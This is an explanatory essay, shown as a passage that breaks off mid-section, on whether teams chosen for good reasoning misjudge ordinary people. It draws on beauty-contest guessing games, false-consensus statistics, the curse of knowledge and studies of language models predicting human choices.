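# Do highly rational groups misjudge ordinary people, and does cognitive diversity help?

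## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Governments, companies and charities often need to predict what large numbers of people will do, such as how many will vote, withdraw their savings or obey a new rule. One way is to find people who reason well and combine their judgments. Psychologists have built tests that identify good reasoners, and forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers put probabilities on future events, have identified accurate forecasters.

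A common objection to choosing a team for good reasoning is that its members may share a way of thinking that most people lack, and so may predict most people's behaviour badly. Suppose a health ministry plans to require masks on trains during a flu outbreak, and asks ten careful reasoners what share of passengers will comply. Each of them looks at the infection figures, judges that a mask is little trouble and protects well, and expects about 85% of passengers to wear one. Only 55% do. Some passengers take the rule as an insult, some copy whoever is sitting opposite, and some stopped trusting the ministry years ago. According to the objection, the team's forecast would have been lower and closer to the truth if it had included a few people who think in these ways.

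The argument has four steps:

1. Choosing people for their rationality narrows the range of minds in a group.
2. The narrower group knows less about how other people think.
3. That knowledge matters for some predictions.
4. Adding people who think differently restores it.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and any of them could be false in the ministry's case. Ten good reasoners might differ from one another as much as ten passengers do. They might think alike but still judge passengers accurately because they have read the compliance figures from the last outbreak. Compliance might depend almost entirely on fines and ticket inspectors, in which case nobody needs to know what passengers think about masks. And a new member who distrusts the ministry might understand that distrust firsthand but know no better than anyone else how many passengers share it.

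### Rationality, intelligence and expertise

Psychologists distinguish rational belief from rational action. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) defines beliefs as rational when they correspond to the way the world is, and actions as rational when they are the best means to a person's goals. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) ties rational belief to the strength of the evidence behind it. This suits forecasting better, since a well-founded forecast can still turn out wrong. Under either definition, a passenger who refuses a mask to keep the respect of friends may be acting rationally, and the team may have misjudged that passenger's goals.

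The best-known test of careful thinking is the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so the question mainly tests whether someone stops to check a tempting answer.

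Questionnaires measure something slightly different, called actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to delay a conclusion. Stanovich and Toplak ask people how far they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", where disagreement earns the higher score. An earlier version of their scale correlated with all 20 parts of their broad test of rational thinking, and on 17 of them it predicted performance beyond what cognitive ability could explain. However, high scorers are no better than low scorers at avoiding myside bias, the habit of judging arguments by whether they favour one's own side. A team picked with this questionnaire could therefore be very good with probabilities but no fairer than anyone else to opinions its members reject. The questionnaire also relies on people describing themselves,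 and Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) point out in *The Ideological Turing Test* that few people would wish to describe themselves as closed-minded.

Calibration comes closest to the forecaster's job. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time across the many predictions they make with 70% confidence.

None of these is the same as intelligence, although they overlap with it. Burgoyne and colleagues gave 331 people tests of both and found a correlation of .54 after allowing for measurement error (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* gives lower correlations, roughly .20 to .35, for single reasoning tasks. The Cognitive Reflection Test is more closely related to intelligence. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (Glöckner and Jekel, 2026) found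 a correlation of .62 with a seven-question version. Superforecasters were roughly the top 2% of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament team, but their average IQ was only at about the 80th percentile, according to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of *Superforecasting*. Expertise is different again because it consists of knowledge of a subject, and an epidemiologist who has that knowledge may still get the bat-and-ball problem wrong.

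### How much does selection narrow a group?

Selecting a group for rationality almost has to narrow the range of thinking in it somewhat, because scores on rationality tests correlate with other beliefs and ways of thinking. Stanovich and Toplak report that open-minded thinking correlates with superstitious thinking at −.44 in a university sample and −.59 in a sample of online workers. A group selected for open-minded thinking will therefore contain less superstitious thinking.

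Suppose that open-mindedness and superstition both follow a bell curve, and take people who score two standard deviations above average on open-mindedness, at about the 98th percentile. With a correlation of −.44, their average superstition is 2 × 0.44 = 0.88 standard deviations below that of the population. Their spread around that average is √(1 − 0.44²), or about 0.90, of the population's spread. The group is therefore much less superstitious on average but almost as varied as the population, and about one member in six would still be more superstitious than the average person. With the stronger correlation of −.59, it would be about one in fourteen. A team of ten might well have no such members, while a pool of several hundred would have dozens. On this trait at least, step 1 looks more plausible for small teams than for large crowds.

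It is also unclear whether high scorers think differently or just make fewer slips. Glöckner and Jekel had 249 people choose between two stocks 250 times, each time using four tips of known reliability. The same mathematical model of the thinking process best fit the choices of both low and high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its predictions matched 84% of choices among the only seven people who got every test question wrong and 91% among those who got every question right. The high scorers seemed to be doing the same thing more consistently. If that held for every task, low scorers would add little to a rational team except mistakes. But the stock task had no tempting wrong answer and involved nothing that people could resent or hold sacred, so it is weak evidence about masks.

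By contrast, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, spoke of "marked similarities" among its best forecasters after meeting them at three conferences (Tetlock, 2015, *Edge Master Class 2015*). But he called this a clinical sense, and earlier in the same session he had described them as a somewhat heterogeneous group.

### Cognitive and demographic diversity

Cognitive diversity means differences in how people represent a problem, reason about it and reach a judgment, while demographic diversity means differences in age, sex, ethnicity, education and the like. Ten economists from ten countries may all treat the mask rule as a matter of costs and incentives, and two sisters from the same village may disagree about whether a ministry should make such rules at all. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) argues that mixed social backgrounds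 can improve a group's thinking insofar as they bring in varied knowledge, perspectives and skills, though it also discusses other routes. Step 4 concerns cognitive diversity, so a team that recruits by age or ethnicity is relying on a proxy whose quality depends on the question.

Cognitive diversity is hard to measure directly. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, studied 500 online conversations in which small groups worked on a logic puzzle. Their measures included group size and the number of different ideas members started with. Such measures capture variety in people's answers, but two people can reach the same answer by different routes, and the routes may matter more for predicting the public.

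### Scoring a forecast

Judging how well a group predicts requires a score, usually the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the ministry's team gives a probability of 0.8 that at least 70% of passengers will comply. If only 55% comply, the team scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If enough passengers comply, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Answering 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a score of 0.64 is much worse than that of someone who gives 0.5 for every question. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles all these figures.

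A score on a single question means little, because a sensible 80% forecast fails one time in five. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions, and the average depends heavily on which questions they choose. A team can earn an excellent average on elections, wars and oil prices and still have a blind spot that only a few of the questions would expose.

### Which predictions depend on how people think?

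Some forecasting questions have nothing to do with how ordinary people think. Tetlock mentions one about the extent of Arctic sea ice, where some superforecasters went wrong because they treated it as a question about global warming, even though ice is rather unpredictable over short periods. Knowing more about the public would not have corrected that error. Other questions depend mostly on a few powerful people. Another question in the tournament was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria in six months, which depended far more on armies and foreign backers than on how the average Syrian reasoned.

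Votes, bank runs and compliance with health rules are different, because the outcome is the sum of what many people decide. A forecaster can be right about the physical facts and still misjudge how people will respond. A rationalist blogger describes a similar case in *Changing British Minds* (2021). Readers had praised the blogger's warning about Covid-19 in February 2020. In June the blogger published calculations meant to show that meeting a few friends was safe, and the same readers called this irresponsible and arrogant. The blogger concluded that people had wanted permission to start worrying but did not want permission to stop. This is one person's recollection of one audience, and the blogger had made no forecast of the reaction that could be scored. But it does show that judging how dangerous a gathering is differs from judging how people will react to being told.

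### Having a way of thinking and knowing that others have it

Step 2 is the most open to challenge, because people can know about ways of thinking they do not share. An atheist with last year's attendance figures can predict next Sunday's church attendance very well, probably better than a devout person who knows only one parish.

In a talk transcribed as *Communicating rationality to the public*, the writer Julia Galef describes a scene from *Star Trek* in which the logical Mr. Spock displays superior weapons to some aliens and expects them to flee. They get angry and attack, and Spock calls their reaction illogical. Galef blames Spock, because he has seen plenty of evidence that others do not reason as he expects and has ignored it, which is a failure of rational belief. By the definition of rational belief, Galef is right, because someone who used all the available evidence about other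 people would not keep making the same mistake about them. But the tests used to select real teams, such as the bat-and-ball problem, do not measure whether a person has used that evidence, for example by noticing how passengers react to a ministry.

Brand and colleagues tested the skill more directly. They asked people on opposite sides of three British disputes (Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism) to write reasons that someone on the other side might give. People who held each view then rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. Depending on the topic, between 54% and 71% of these imitated reasons received at least as much agreement as the average reason written by someone who held the view. This suggests that ordinary people can often give reasons for a view they reject that its holders would agree with. A forecaster also has to know how common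 the view is.

Stanovich and Toplak describe a case from their own laboratory in which that kind of knowledge was missing. Their open-mindedness questionnaire included statements such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." The researchers were all secular and did not see that "belief" could mean different things to different people. They now suggest that a secular person might think of a preference for Pepsi over Coke, while a religious person might think of belief in God. The wording made religious people look more closed-minded than they were. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak write that greater intellectual diversity in their laboratory might have prevented the mistake.

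This is about the closest real example of the whole argument, since experts on rationality misjudged how ordinary people would read a sentence. It supports step 4 only weakly, because there was no comparison laboratory with religious members and the researchers noticed the problem from other teams' published correlations with religiosity, which were so high that they looked wrong.

In his seminar, Tetlock gives a more vivid example of how differently superforecasters and ordinary people think. He says that when ordinary people think of all the ways they might never have met their partner, such as a missed train or a different job, they become more convinced that the meeting was fated. Superforecasters, he says, "look at you as if you're crazy" and readily accept that they could have married someone else. Experiments support the claim about ordinary people. *From what might have been to what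 must have been* (Kray, George and colleagues, 2010), which Tetlock co-wrote, found that reflecting on how a turning point in life could have gone otherwise strengthened the sense that "it was meant to be". The claim about superforecasters is Tetlock's description of people he knew well.

The example shows that superforecasters think differently from other people, but not that they predict other people badly, because nobody had asked them how others would answer. A superforecaster who finds the belief absurd could still look up how many people hold it. Another of Tetlock's remarks is slightly better evidence of bad prediction. He said superforecasters are more likely than others to be puzzled by the anger at the economist Larry Summers, who had wondered in a World Bank memo whether Central Africa was under-polluted. People puzzled by a public reaction probably did not expect it, but Tetlock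 offered no measurements here either. A proper test would ask superforecasters and a random sample of adults to estimate what share of the public believes they were meant to meet their partner, and then score both groups against a survey.

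## Why might highly rational people misjudge how others will act?

Tetlock's remarks suggest that some ordinary reactions puzzle superforecasters, but they do not explain why good reasoning would make anyone worse at predicting other people. There are at least two possible reasons: a careful person might overestimate how much others reason, or might use their own reactions to predict everyone else's. Economists have studied the first mistake with a simple guessing game in which the mathematically correct solution almost always loses.

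### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a game economists call a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average number wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investors to readers entering a newspaper competition to pick the prettiest faces. The prize went to the reader whose choices best matched the average choice, so a sensible entrant ignored personal taste and tried to guess what other entrants would guess.

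Suppose a player thinks that the others will pick at random. Their average will be about 50, so the best reply is two thirds of that, or 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to work this out should choose two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. Further steps give 14.8, 9.9 and 6.6, and the numbers keep shrinking towards 0. Level-k reasoning is a model of this process. A level-0 player picks at random, and a player at any higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below. The guess at level k is 50 × (2/3)^k.

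If players may choose decimals, 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only number everyone could choose without anyone wanting to change. If everyone chose 30, the target would be 20, and any one player would do better by choosing a lower number. The same is true of every number except 0. Game theorists can also reach 0 by elimination. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and nobody has a reason to choose a higher number. If all players see this, the target cannot exceed 44.4. If all players also know that all players see it, the target cannot exceed 29.6. Repeating the argument forever leaves only 0.

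Each round of elimination needs a further assumption about other people. Rationality alone only rules out choosing a number above 66.7. To choose 0, a player must also believe that everyone else is rational, that everyone believes this of everyone else, and so on without end. A single careless player who picks 60 would lift the target above 0. If a quarter of the players pick at random, a quarter choose 33.3, a quarter 22.2 and a quarter 0, the average is 26.4 and the target is 17.6. A perfectly rational player who knew this mixture would choose about 17.6, and the players who chose 0 would lose even though every step of their deduction was valid.

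### Three newspaper contests

In 1997, three publications invited readers to play a game for prizes such as a pair of return flights from London to New York. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared the results from about 7,900 entries.

| Contest | Entries | Average guess | Two thirds of the average | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (UK business daily, whole numbers only) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 12.61 | 13 |
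| *Expansión* (Spanish business daily, numbers from 1 to 100) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.98 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (German science magazine) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.72 | 14.7 |

The most popular guesses in all three contests were around 33, around 22 and at the equilibrium, which accounted for about 13% of entries. In readers' comments, Nagel and colleagues found nobody who had stopped after exactly four steps of reasoning. People took one, two or perhaps three steps, or saw where the sequence was heading and went straight to the equilibrium.

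In each contest, a reader who stopped at 22.2 came closer to the target than one who chose the equilibrium, 0. In *Spektrum*, for instance, 22.2 missed by 7.5, 0 missed by 14.7 and 33.3 missed by 18.6. A third step, to 14.8, was almost exactly right, but the mathematics gives no reason to stop after three steps. Extra thinking time did not reliably help either. In the first laboratory sessions in Bonn, students had about five minutes and none of them chose 0. When students in Barcelona had a week, about 7% chose 0, which is not a better guess in this game.

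Nagel and colleagues also took a random sample of 50 *Spektrum* readers whose comments described the equilibrium. These readers still had to decide how far other readers would follow the reasoning that leads to it. Twenty-one of them (42%) chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers, but 19 of them stayed below 10.

Multiplying a guess by 1.5 gives the average that the player seems to have expected. The 50 readers' mean guess was 6, which implies an expected average of 9, but the true average was 22. The 29 who adjusted must have guessed about 10 on average, which implies an expected average of 15. So even the people who realised that others would guess above the equilibrium of 0 underestimated how far above it they would guess. Some who sent in 0 may have cared more about showing that they knew the theory than about winning.

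Nagel and colleagues describe the choice of 0 as a case of false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people think as one does. Most entrants instead underestimated other readers' reasoning, as the level-k model would predict. The average *Spektrum* guess was 22, which corresponds to an expected average of 33. On average, entrants as a whole guessed 7.4 too high, while readers who had found the equilibrium guessed 8.7 too low, an error of about the same size.

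Quite a few entrants used a spreadsheet to calculate the best reply to an imagined mixture of guesses, usually with many at 33 and 22. Twenty-one *Spektrum* entrants reported first trying the game on other people. Half of them chose a number from 12 to 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. All three winning numbers were in that range. One of the twenty-one had organised a contest with 150 players in an internet newsgroup, where the winning number was 14.81. He then sent *Spektrum* 14.2 and came very close to winning.

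This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it rests on ten or eleven good guesses by people who volunteered to explain what they had done. People who run a trial may also be better guessers to begin with. And a trial did not always help. Another reader played the game with her maths class and then submitted the class's joint bid, which was close to 0.

### Chess players, students and game theorists

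Strong chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead, but they neither reasoned too many steps ahead in the guessing game nor judged it unusually well in a contest on the ChessBase website, which more than 6,000 chess players entered. Bühren and Frank (2009) report in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* that the average guess was 32.2 and the target was 21.48. The 28 grandmasters averaged 33.0, and their individual guesses were no closer to the target than other players' guesses. In the preliminary analysis, a player's guess was one unit closer to the target for every 333 points of chess rating, which Bühren and Frank call a tiny amount. They also point out that chess masters rely on a large memory for patterns of pieces, so chess strength is a poor measure of general rationality.

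The contest also shows that the right depth of reasoning depends on who else is playing. A guess of 14.8 was almost perfect among readers of *Spektrum*. Among chess players it was 6.7 too low, and 22.2 was nearly right. Two of the three winners reasoned that most people would choose about 33 and went one step further. The third asked various groups, including maths classes, before entering.

Some tests of mental ability predict how people play. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reviews laboratory studies in which people with higher scores chose lower numbers. In one of these studies, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found this pattern with the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball problem, but not with a test of abstract visual puzzles.

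Choosing a lower number only helps if the other players choose low numbers too, so findings about whether people adjust to their opponents are more useful. According to the same review, Gill and Prowse found that high scorers responded better to differences in their opponents' ability, and Fehr and Huck found that people below a certain level of ability did not adjust at all. In a 2025 study, Gill and colleagues distinguished cognitive ability from good judgment and found that people with higher ability chose numbers closer to 0. People with good judgment also chose lower numbers on average than people with poor judgment, but were less inclined to choose 0 itself. If that result holds up, a team picked for judgment should be less prone to this error than a team picked only for cognitive ability.

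Experts can also misjudge other people when most of their experience comes from other experts. In a study by Grosskopf and Nagel, guesses in groups of 18 averaged 19 among conference audiences and 29 among first-year economics students. The winning number was therefore about 12.7 among the experts and 19.5 among the students. A game theorist who had learned to win against colleagues would guess about 7 too low in a room of students.

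People can also adjust to their opponents and still be wrong about them. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player version of the game against two other students and then against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students' guesses averaged 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. Most of the change came from the 12 students the researchers had classified as strong strategic reasoners, so these students were not applying one rule to everybody. Students who chose 0 said they expected the chatbots to reason well or to cooperate, but both chatbots chose 50, the guess of someone who has not started to reason about the game. These students still beat the chatbots, because one guess of 0 and two of 50 give a target of 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

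### Expecting others to be rational

The same tendency appears outside the guessing game, in language models as well as people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models predict people's answers to nearly 10,000 choices between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with this rule at 0.94, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's answers came closer to people's real choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose. Part of the gap between the two correlations is an artefact, because GPT-4o and the rule each gave one answer per problem, whereas the human data were percentages.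 Expected value is also a narrow standard, since someone who badly needs $5 has a good reason to refuse a gamble that pays slightly more on average.

People also interpret one another's choices as if they were rational. In an experiment by Jern and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues repeated with language models, participants ranked 47 choices that someone had made between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model that treats the chooser as rational. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding by Faro and Rottenstreich that people expect others to follow expected value more closely than they themselves do. People seem more at ease with rational opponents, too. In a study by Eichberger and colleagues that Alekseenko and colleagues describe, 72% of participants felt they could predict a game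 theorist better than a granny.

Overestimating other people therefore seems to be common. None of these experiments shows that highly rational people do it more, but such people may make larger errors in games like the beauty contest, because only someone who can find the equilibrium can wrongly expect others to find it.

### Newer models in the guessing game

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. In December 2025, the press reported a similar result from the guessing game, for example in The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025). The reports covered research by Alekseenko and colleagues, who recreated 16 versions of earlier human experiments with five models from 2024 and 2025 and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. According to HSE University's press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the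 models often played "too smart" and lost.

The data are less clear than that. Alekseenko and colleagues mainly compared the models' guesses with the average human guess, and the models usually guessed lower. But anyone trying to win should guess below the average, because the target is only a fraction of it. The table compares the models' average guesses with the target in the four versions that had 18 players and a known human average.

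| Opponents and target | Human average | Target | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two thirds of the average | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
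| Conference audiences, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Nine of the 20 model averages are above the target, which means that the model underestimated its opponents' reasoning. Only Llama's averages were below the target in all four versions, and three of them were far below it. The instructions also told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so its guess may partly imitate a student's. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports nearly the opposite result, with simulated players reasoning at level 0 or 1, below most human players.

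*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models against records of real players. The models saw the averages from earlier rounds and then tried to win the next one. The best model won 17% of sessions, Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. These rates are hard to judge on their own, because an average player would win about 17% of the time in a group of six but only 5 or 6% in a group of 18. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, won 17%, while OpenAI's newer reasoning models won between 8% and 11%. Too much reasoning could explain this gap, but win rates do not show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high.

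Huang and colleagues also found that models could describe how people act fairly well, even though the models' own choices were a poor guide to it. They had models make the opening move in several economic games many times, and also had them estimate directly how a population of players would divide. They compared both results with the moves of real players. The error was the average distance the predicted moves would have to shift, on a 100-point scale, to match the real ones. It was 24.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol's own moves but only 6.5 for its direct estimate. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 26.7 and 8.9.

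### One's own reaction as evidence

People who lack a good description of the public often predict others' reactions from their own. In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board, and then to estimate how many other students would agree to do so. Students who agreed estimated about 62% on average, while those who refused estimated about 33%, so both groups thought they were in the majority. The researchers named this the false consensus effect and regarded it as a bias.

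The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1990 that much of the effect could be sound statistics. A person's own answer is a sample of one from the population, and a sample of one is still evidence. Suppose you have no idea how many students would wear the board, so that every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. You then find that you would say yes yourself. If the true share is s, the chance that a random student says yes is also s, so your answer makes a share of 80% four times as likely as a share of 20%. Weighting each possible share by s gives an expected share of

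∫s² ds ÷ ∫s ds = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, someone who would say no should expect a share of 1/3. Perfectly rational students who agreed and refused would therefore differ by 33 percentage points in their estimates. The real students differed by about 29.

Projection of this kind makes a typical person more accurate. Across many questions where the true share of people answering yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, someone who always estimates 1/2 has an average squared error of 1/12 (0.083). A random member of the population who estimates 2/3 after answering yes and 1/3 after answering no has an average squared error of 1/18 (0.056), a third lower. But if the forecaster's own answers are unrelated to the population's, the same rule gives an error of 1/9 (0.111), a third higher than always estimating 1/2.

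In 1987, the psychologist Stephen Hoch asked people to predict the attitudes of others and found that many would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. Doing so helps when forecasters resemble the people in question and have little other information about them. The common advice not to assume that others are like oneself can therefore make an ordinary forecaster less accurate. This advice suits people who are unusual in a way that affects the answer, which may be true of a team selected for rationality.

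### When a selected team treats itself as a sample

Suppose a team of 20 careful reasoners wants to know what share of the public will accept a free flu vaccine, and all 20 would accept it themselves. With a uniform prior, k yeses in n random draws from the public give an expected share of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the members count their own answers as random draws, they will expect 21/22 of the public, or about 95%, to accept. If the true share is 40%, they are wrong by about 55 percentage points. A team of 100 who would all accept would do worse, because they would expect 101/102, or about 99%.

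Discussion makes this error bigger. A member who knows only their own answer expects a share of 2/3, and the average of 20 such estimates is still 2/3, which is 27 points too high. The estimate rises to 95% only when the members compare answers and each treats the other 19 as new evidence.

The formula is correct, but the mistake is treating a selected sample as a random one. In a random sample, 20 yeses would be about a million times as likely if the true share were 80% as if it were 40%, since (0.8/0.4)²⁰ is 1,048,576. But if careful reasoners nearly always accept vaccines, whatever the rest of the public does, then 20 yeses from them are about equally likely in either case and provide almost no evidence about the true share.

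A rational team that knows about the selection can correct for it. Suppose the members believe that one adult in ten is as careful as they are, and they know nothing about the other nine. From their own answers, they estimate that about 95% of the careful adults will accept the vaccine. For everyone else, they use a uniform prior, which gives 50%. The expected share is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.545. This estimate is still about 15 points too high, but the correction removes most of the error without a new member or a survey.

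To make this correction, the members need to notice how they were selected and judge how much that matters for the question. If the question were about pizza toppings, their answers might be almost as good as those of a random sample. But when the question is about vaccines, they may know that they all did well on a reasoning test and have no idea whether people who do well on such tests feel differently about vaccines. Such a connection is easy to miss, as Stanovich and Toplak found with their questions about "belief".

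### The curse of knowledge

People who know something also find it hard to imagine how things look to someone who doesn't. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, had people tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would name the song. The tappers predicted 50%, but the listeners named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks.

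The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber had called this problem the curse of knowledge a year earlier. In their experiment, one group of participants forecast companies' profits from earlier figures. Another group, who had also seen the actual profits, predicted the first group's forecasts. Their predictions were biased towards the actual profits, even though they could earn more by ignoring that information. When the informed participants traded with one another in a market, the bias fell by about half.

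This differs from projection because the forecaster need not have unusual tastes or opinions. Members of the vaccine team who had read the trial results would know that serious side effects are rare, and might overestimate how many other people know it. Skill with probabilities would not obviously protect them, because they would have to set aside a fact they had already weighed correctly. They also could not calculate a correction, as they could for a selected sample, unless they had some idea of what the public had read or heard about the vaccine.

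## Are more rational or more expert people worse at predicting ordinary behaviour?

Everyone, including careful reasoners, can wrongly assume that others think as they do or know what they know. Step 2 of the argument requires that a group chosen for good reasoning know less than other people about how the public thinks. Researchers have tested this in several ways, but most studies measured only one of rationality, intelligence and expertise, so a finding about professors may not apply to people who solve the bat-and-ball problem.

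### Guessing what psychologists have found

The most direct test comes from six studies by the Yale psychologists Anton Gollwitzer and John Bargh, published in 2018, with 1,143 participants. They measured what they called social psychological skill, a layperson's ability to predict how people in general feel, think and behave in social situations. They asked participants questions that psychologists had already answered by experiment. In the three examples Neuroscience News gives, people on average work harder alone than in a group, feel less responsible for their behaviour when they are in a group, and feel no better after taking their anger out on a stuffed doll.

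People with higher cognitive ability and people who enjoyed complex problems answered more of these questions correctly. Introverts did better than extroverts, and people who were lonely or had low self-esteem also did relatively well. Gollwitzer suggested that such people may spend more time watching others or be less motivated to see human nature in a flattering light. People who were less prone to deceiving themselves also scored higher, which fits this suggestion. Gollwitzer and Bargh also found that the skill was distinct from general test-taking ability and from an intuitive grasp of physics.

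These results count against step 2. If thinking like most people greatly helped in predicting them, average reasoners should have predicted better than very able ones, but they did not.

The advantage of good reasoners may be small, however. Al Droubi and Abuhayyeh (2020), in *Social psychological skill in a cross-cultural setting*, gave 605 medical and dental students in Jordan 20 of the questions and the bat-and-ball problem. The 43% who solved the problem averaged 12.75 correct answers and the rest averaged 11.89, a gap of 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student who solved the problem would outscore a random student who did not about 60% of the time.

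One puzzle is also a rough measure of careful thinking, since some students may solve it because they are better at arithmetic. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, found that the full Cognitive Reflection Test predicts many beliefs and judgments better than ordinary maths tests. They attribute the test's advantage to differences in people's readiness to stop and think. The Jordanian result could reflect that readiness, mathematical ability or both.

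The students found some questions much harder than others. About 91% knew that people tend to take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. Only 37% knew that venting anger does not reduce it. Just 8% correctly answered a question about overjustification, in which a reward for an activity weakens a person's own interest in it.

Al Droubi and Abuhayyeh also described a situation like Solomon Asch's experiment, in which a person hears everyone else in a group give an obviously wrong answer. Of the students, 77% predicted that most people would go along with the group, but only 18% thought they would themselves. Most of the students therefore did not assume that other people would react as they expected to react themselves. Those who expected others to conform had probably noticed conformity around them or read about it.

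The test is limited as evidence about forecasting. It covers only the direction of an effect, whereas a health ministry needs to know whether 55% or 85% of passengers will wear a mask. A well-read person may know the answer about anger from a magazine, which is a good way to learn about people but will not help with a question nobody has studied. Most of the research behind the questions is American, and Al Droubi and Abuhayyeh point out that Jordanians may behave differently in some of the situations. A few answers marked wrong could therefore be right about the people the students knew.

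The samples also contained few people as unusual as superforecasters. Accuracy could rise with reasoning ability across the normal range and then fall among the top 2%, although nothing in the results suggests that it does. The questions are mostly about effort, responsibility and self-esteem. They do not cover what people resent or hold sacred, which is where Stanovich and Toplak's secular laboratory misjudged how people would read the word "belief".

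### Does it take a typical mind to understand typical people?

Gollwitzer, Bargh and two colleagues later asked whether people with more autistic traits were worse at the same kind of test. The study bears on whether a person has to think like most people to predict them, though autistic traits are not a measure of rationality. According to *Those with autism make good social psychologists*, a report on the research, 6,595 people from 104 countries took an online quiz, and those with autistic traits scored slightly higher. Gollwitzer's explanation was that someone can answer a question about people in general analytically, without reading any particular person's mind.

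The advantage was tiny. The correlation between autistic traits and quiz scores was 0.05, so the traits accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in scores. In *Divergent contributions of autistic traits to social psychological knowledge* (2019), Taylor, Livingston and colleagues then looked separately at the ten statements in the autism questionnaire and found opposing relationships that the overall figure had hidden. People who found it hard to return to a task after an interruption tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.20), while people who found it hard to work out the intentions of characters in a story tended to score lower (−0.19). In *Social Psychological Skill in Autism* (2021), Taylor used more reliable measures and found that autistic traits did not predict the skill on their own.

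The follow-up therefore gives little reason to think that people with unusual minds are better at predicting the public, or that they are generally worse at it. It depends on the trait. Someone who struggles to see what a character in a novel wants may also know less about people in general, but a team chosen with reasoning puzzles need not have a higher share of such people than the public does.

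Clever people could also misjudge the public by assuming that everyone is selfish, but indirect evidence suggests that they don't usually take such a bleak view. *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht) found that many laypeople believe cynics are cleverer than others. But in data on about 200,000 people from 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic skill. The evidence is indirect because nobody scored the cynics' predictions.

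### Academics, students and online workers

Expertise is easier to study than rationality because researchers can look up who is a professor. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) compared how well academics and several other groups predicted the results of the same experiment. They first ran the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Nearly 10,000 workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair. Everyone received $1 for taking part. The job had 18 versions, called treatments, which differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. Some offered a bonus for points, some promised money to charity, and others used psychological motives such as comparison with other workers.

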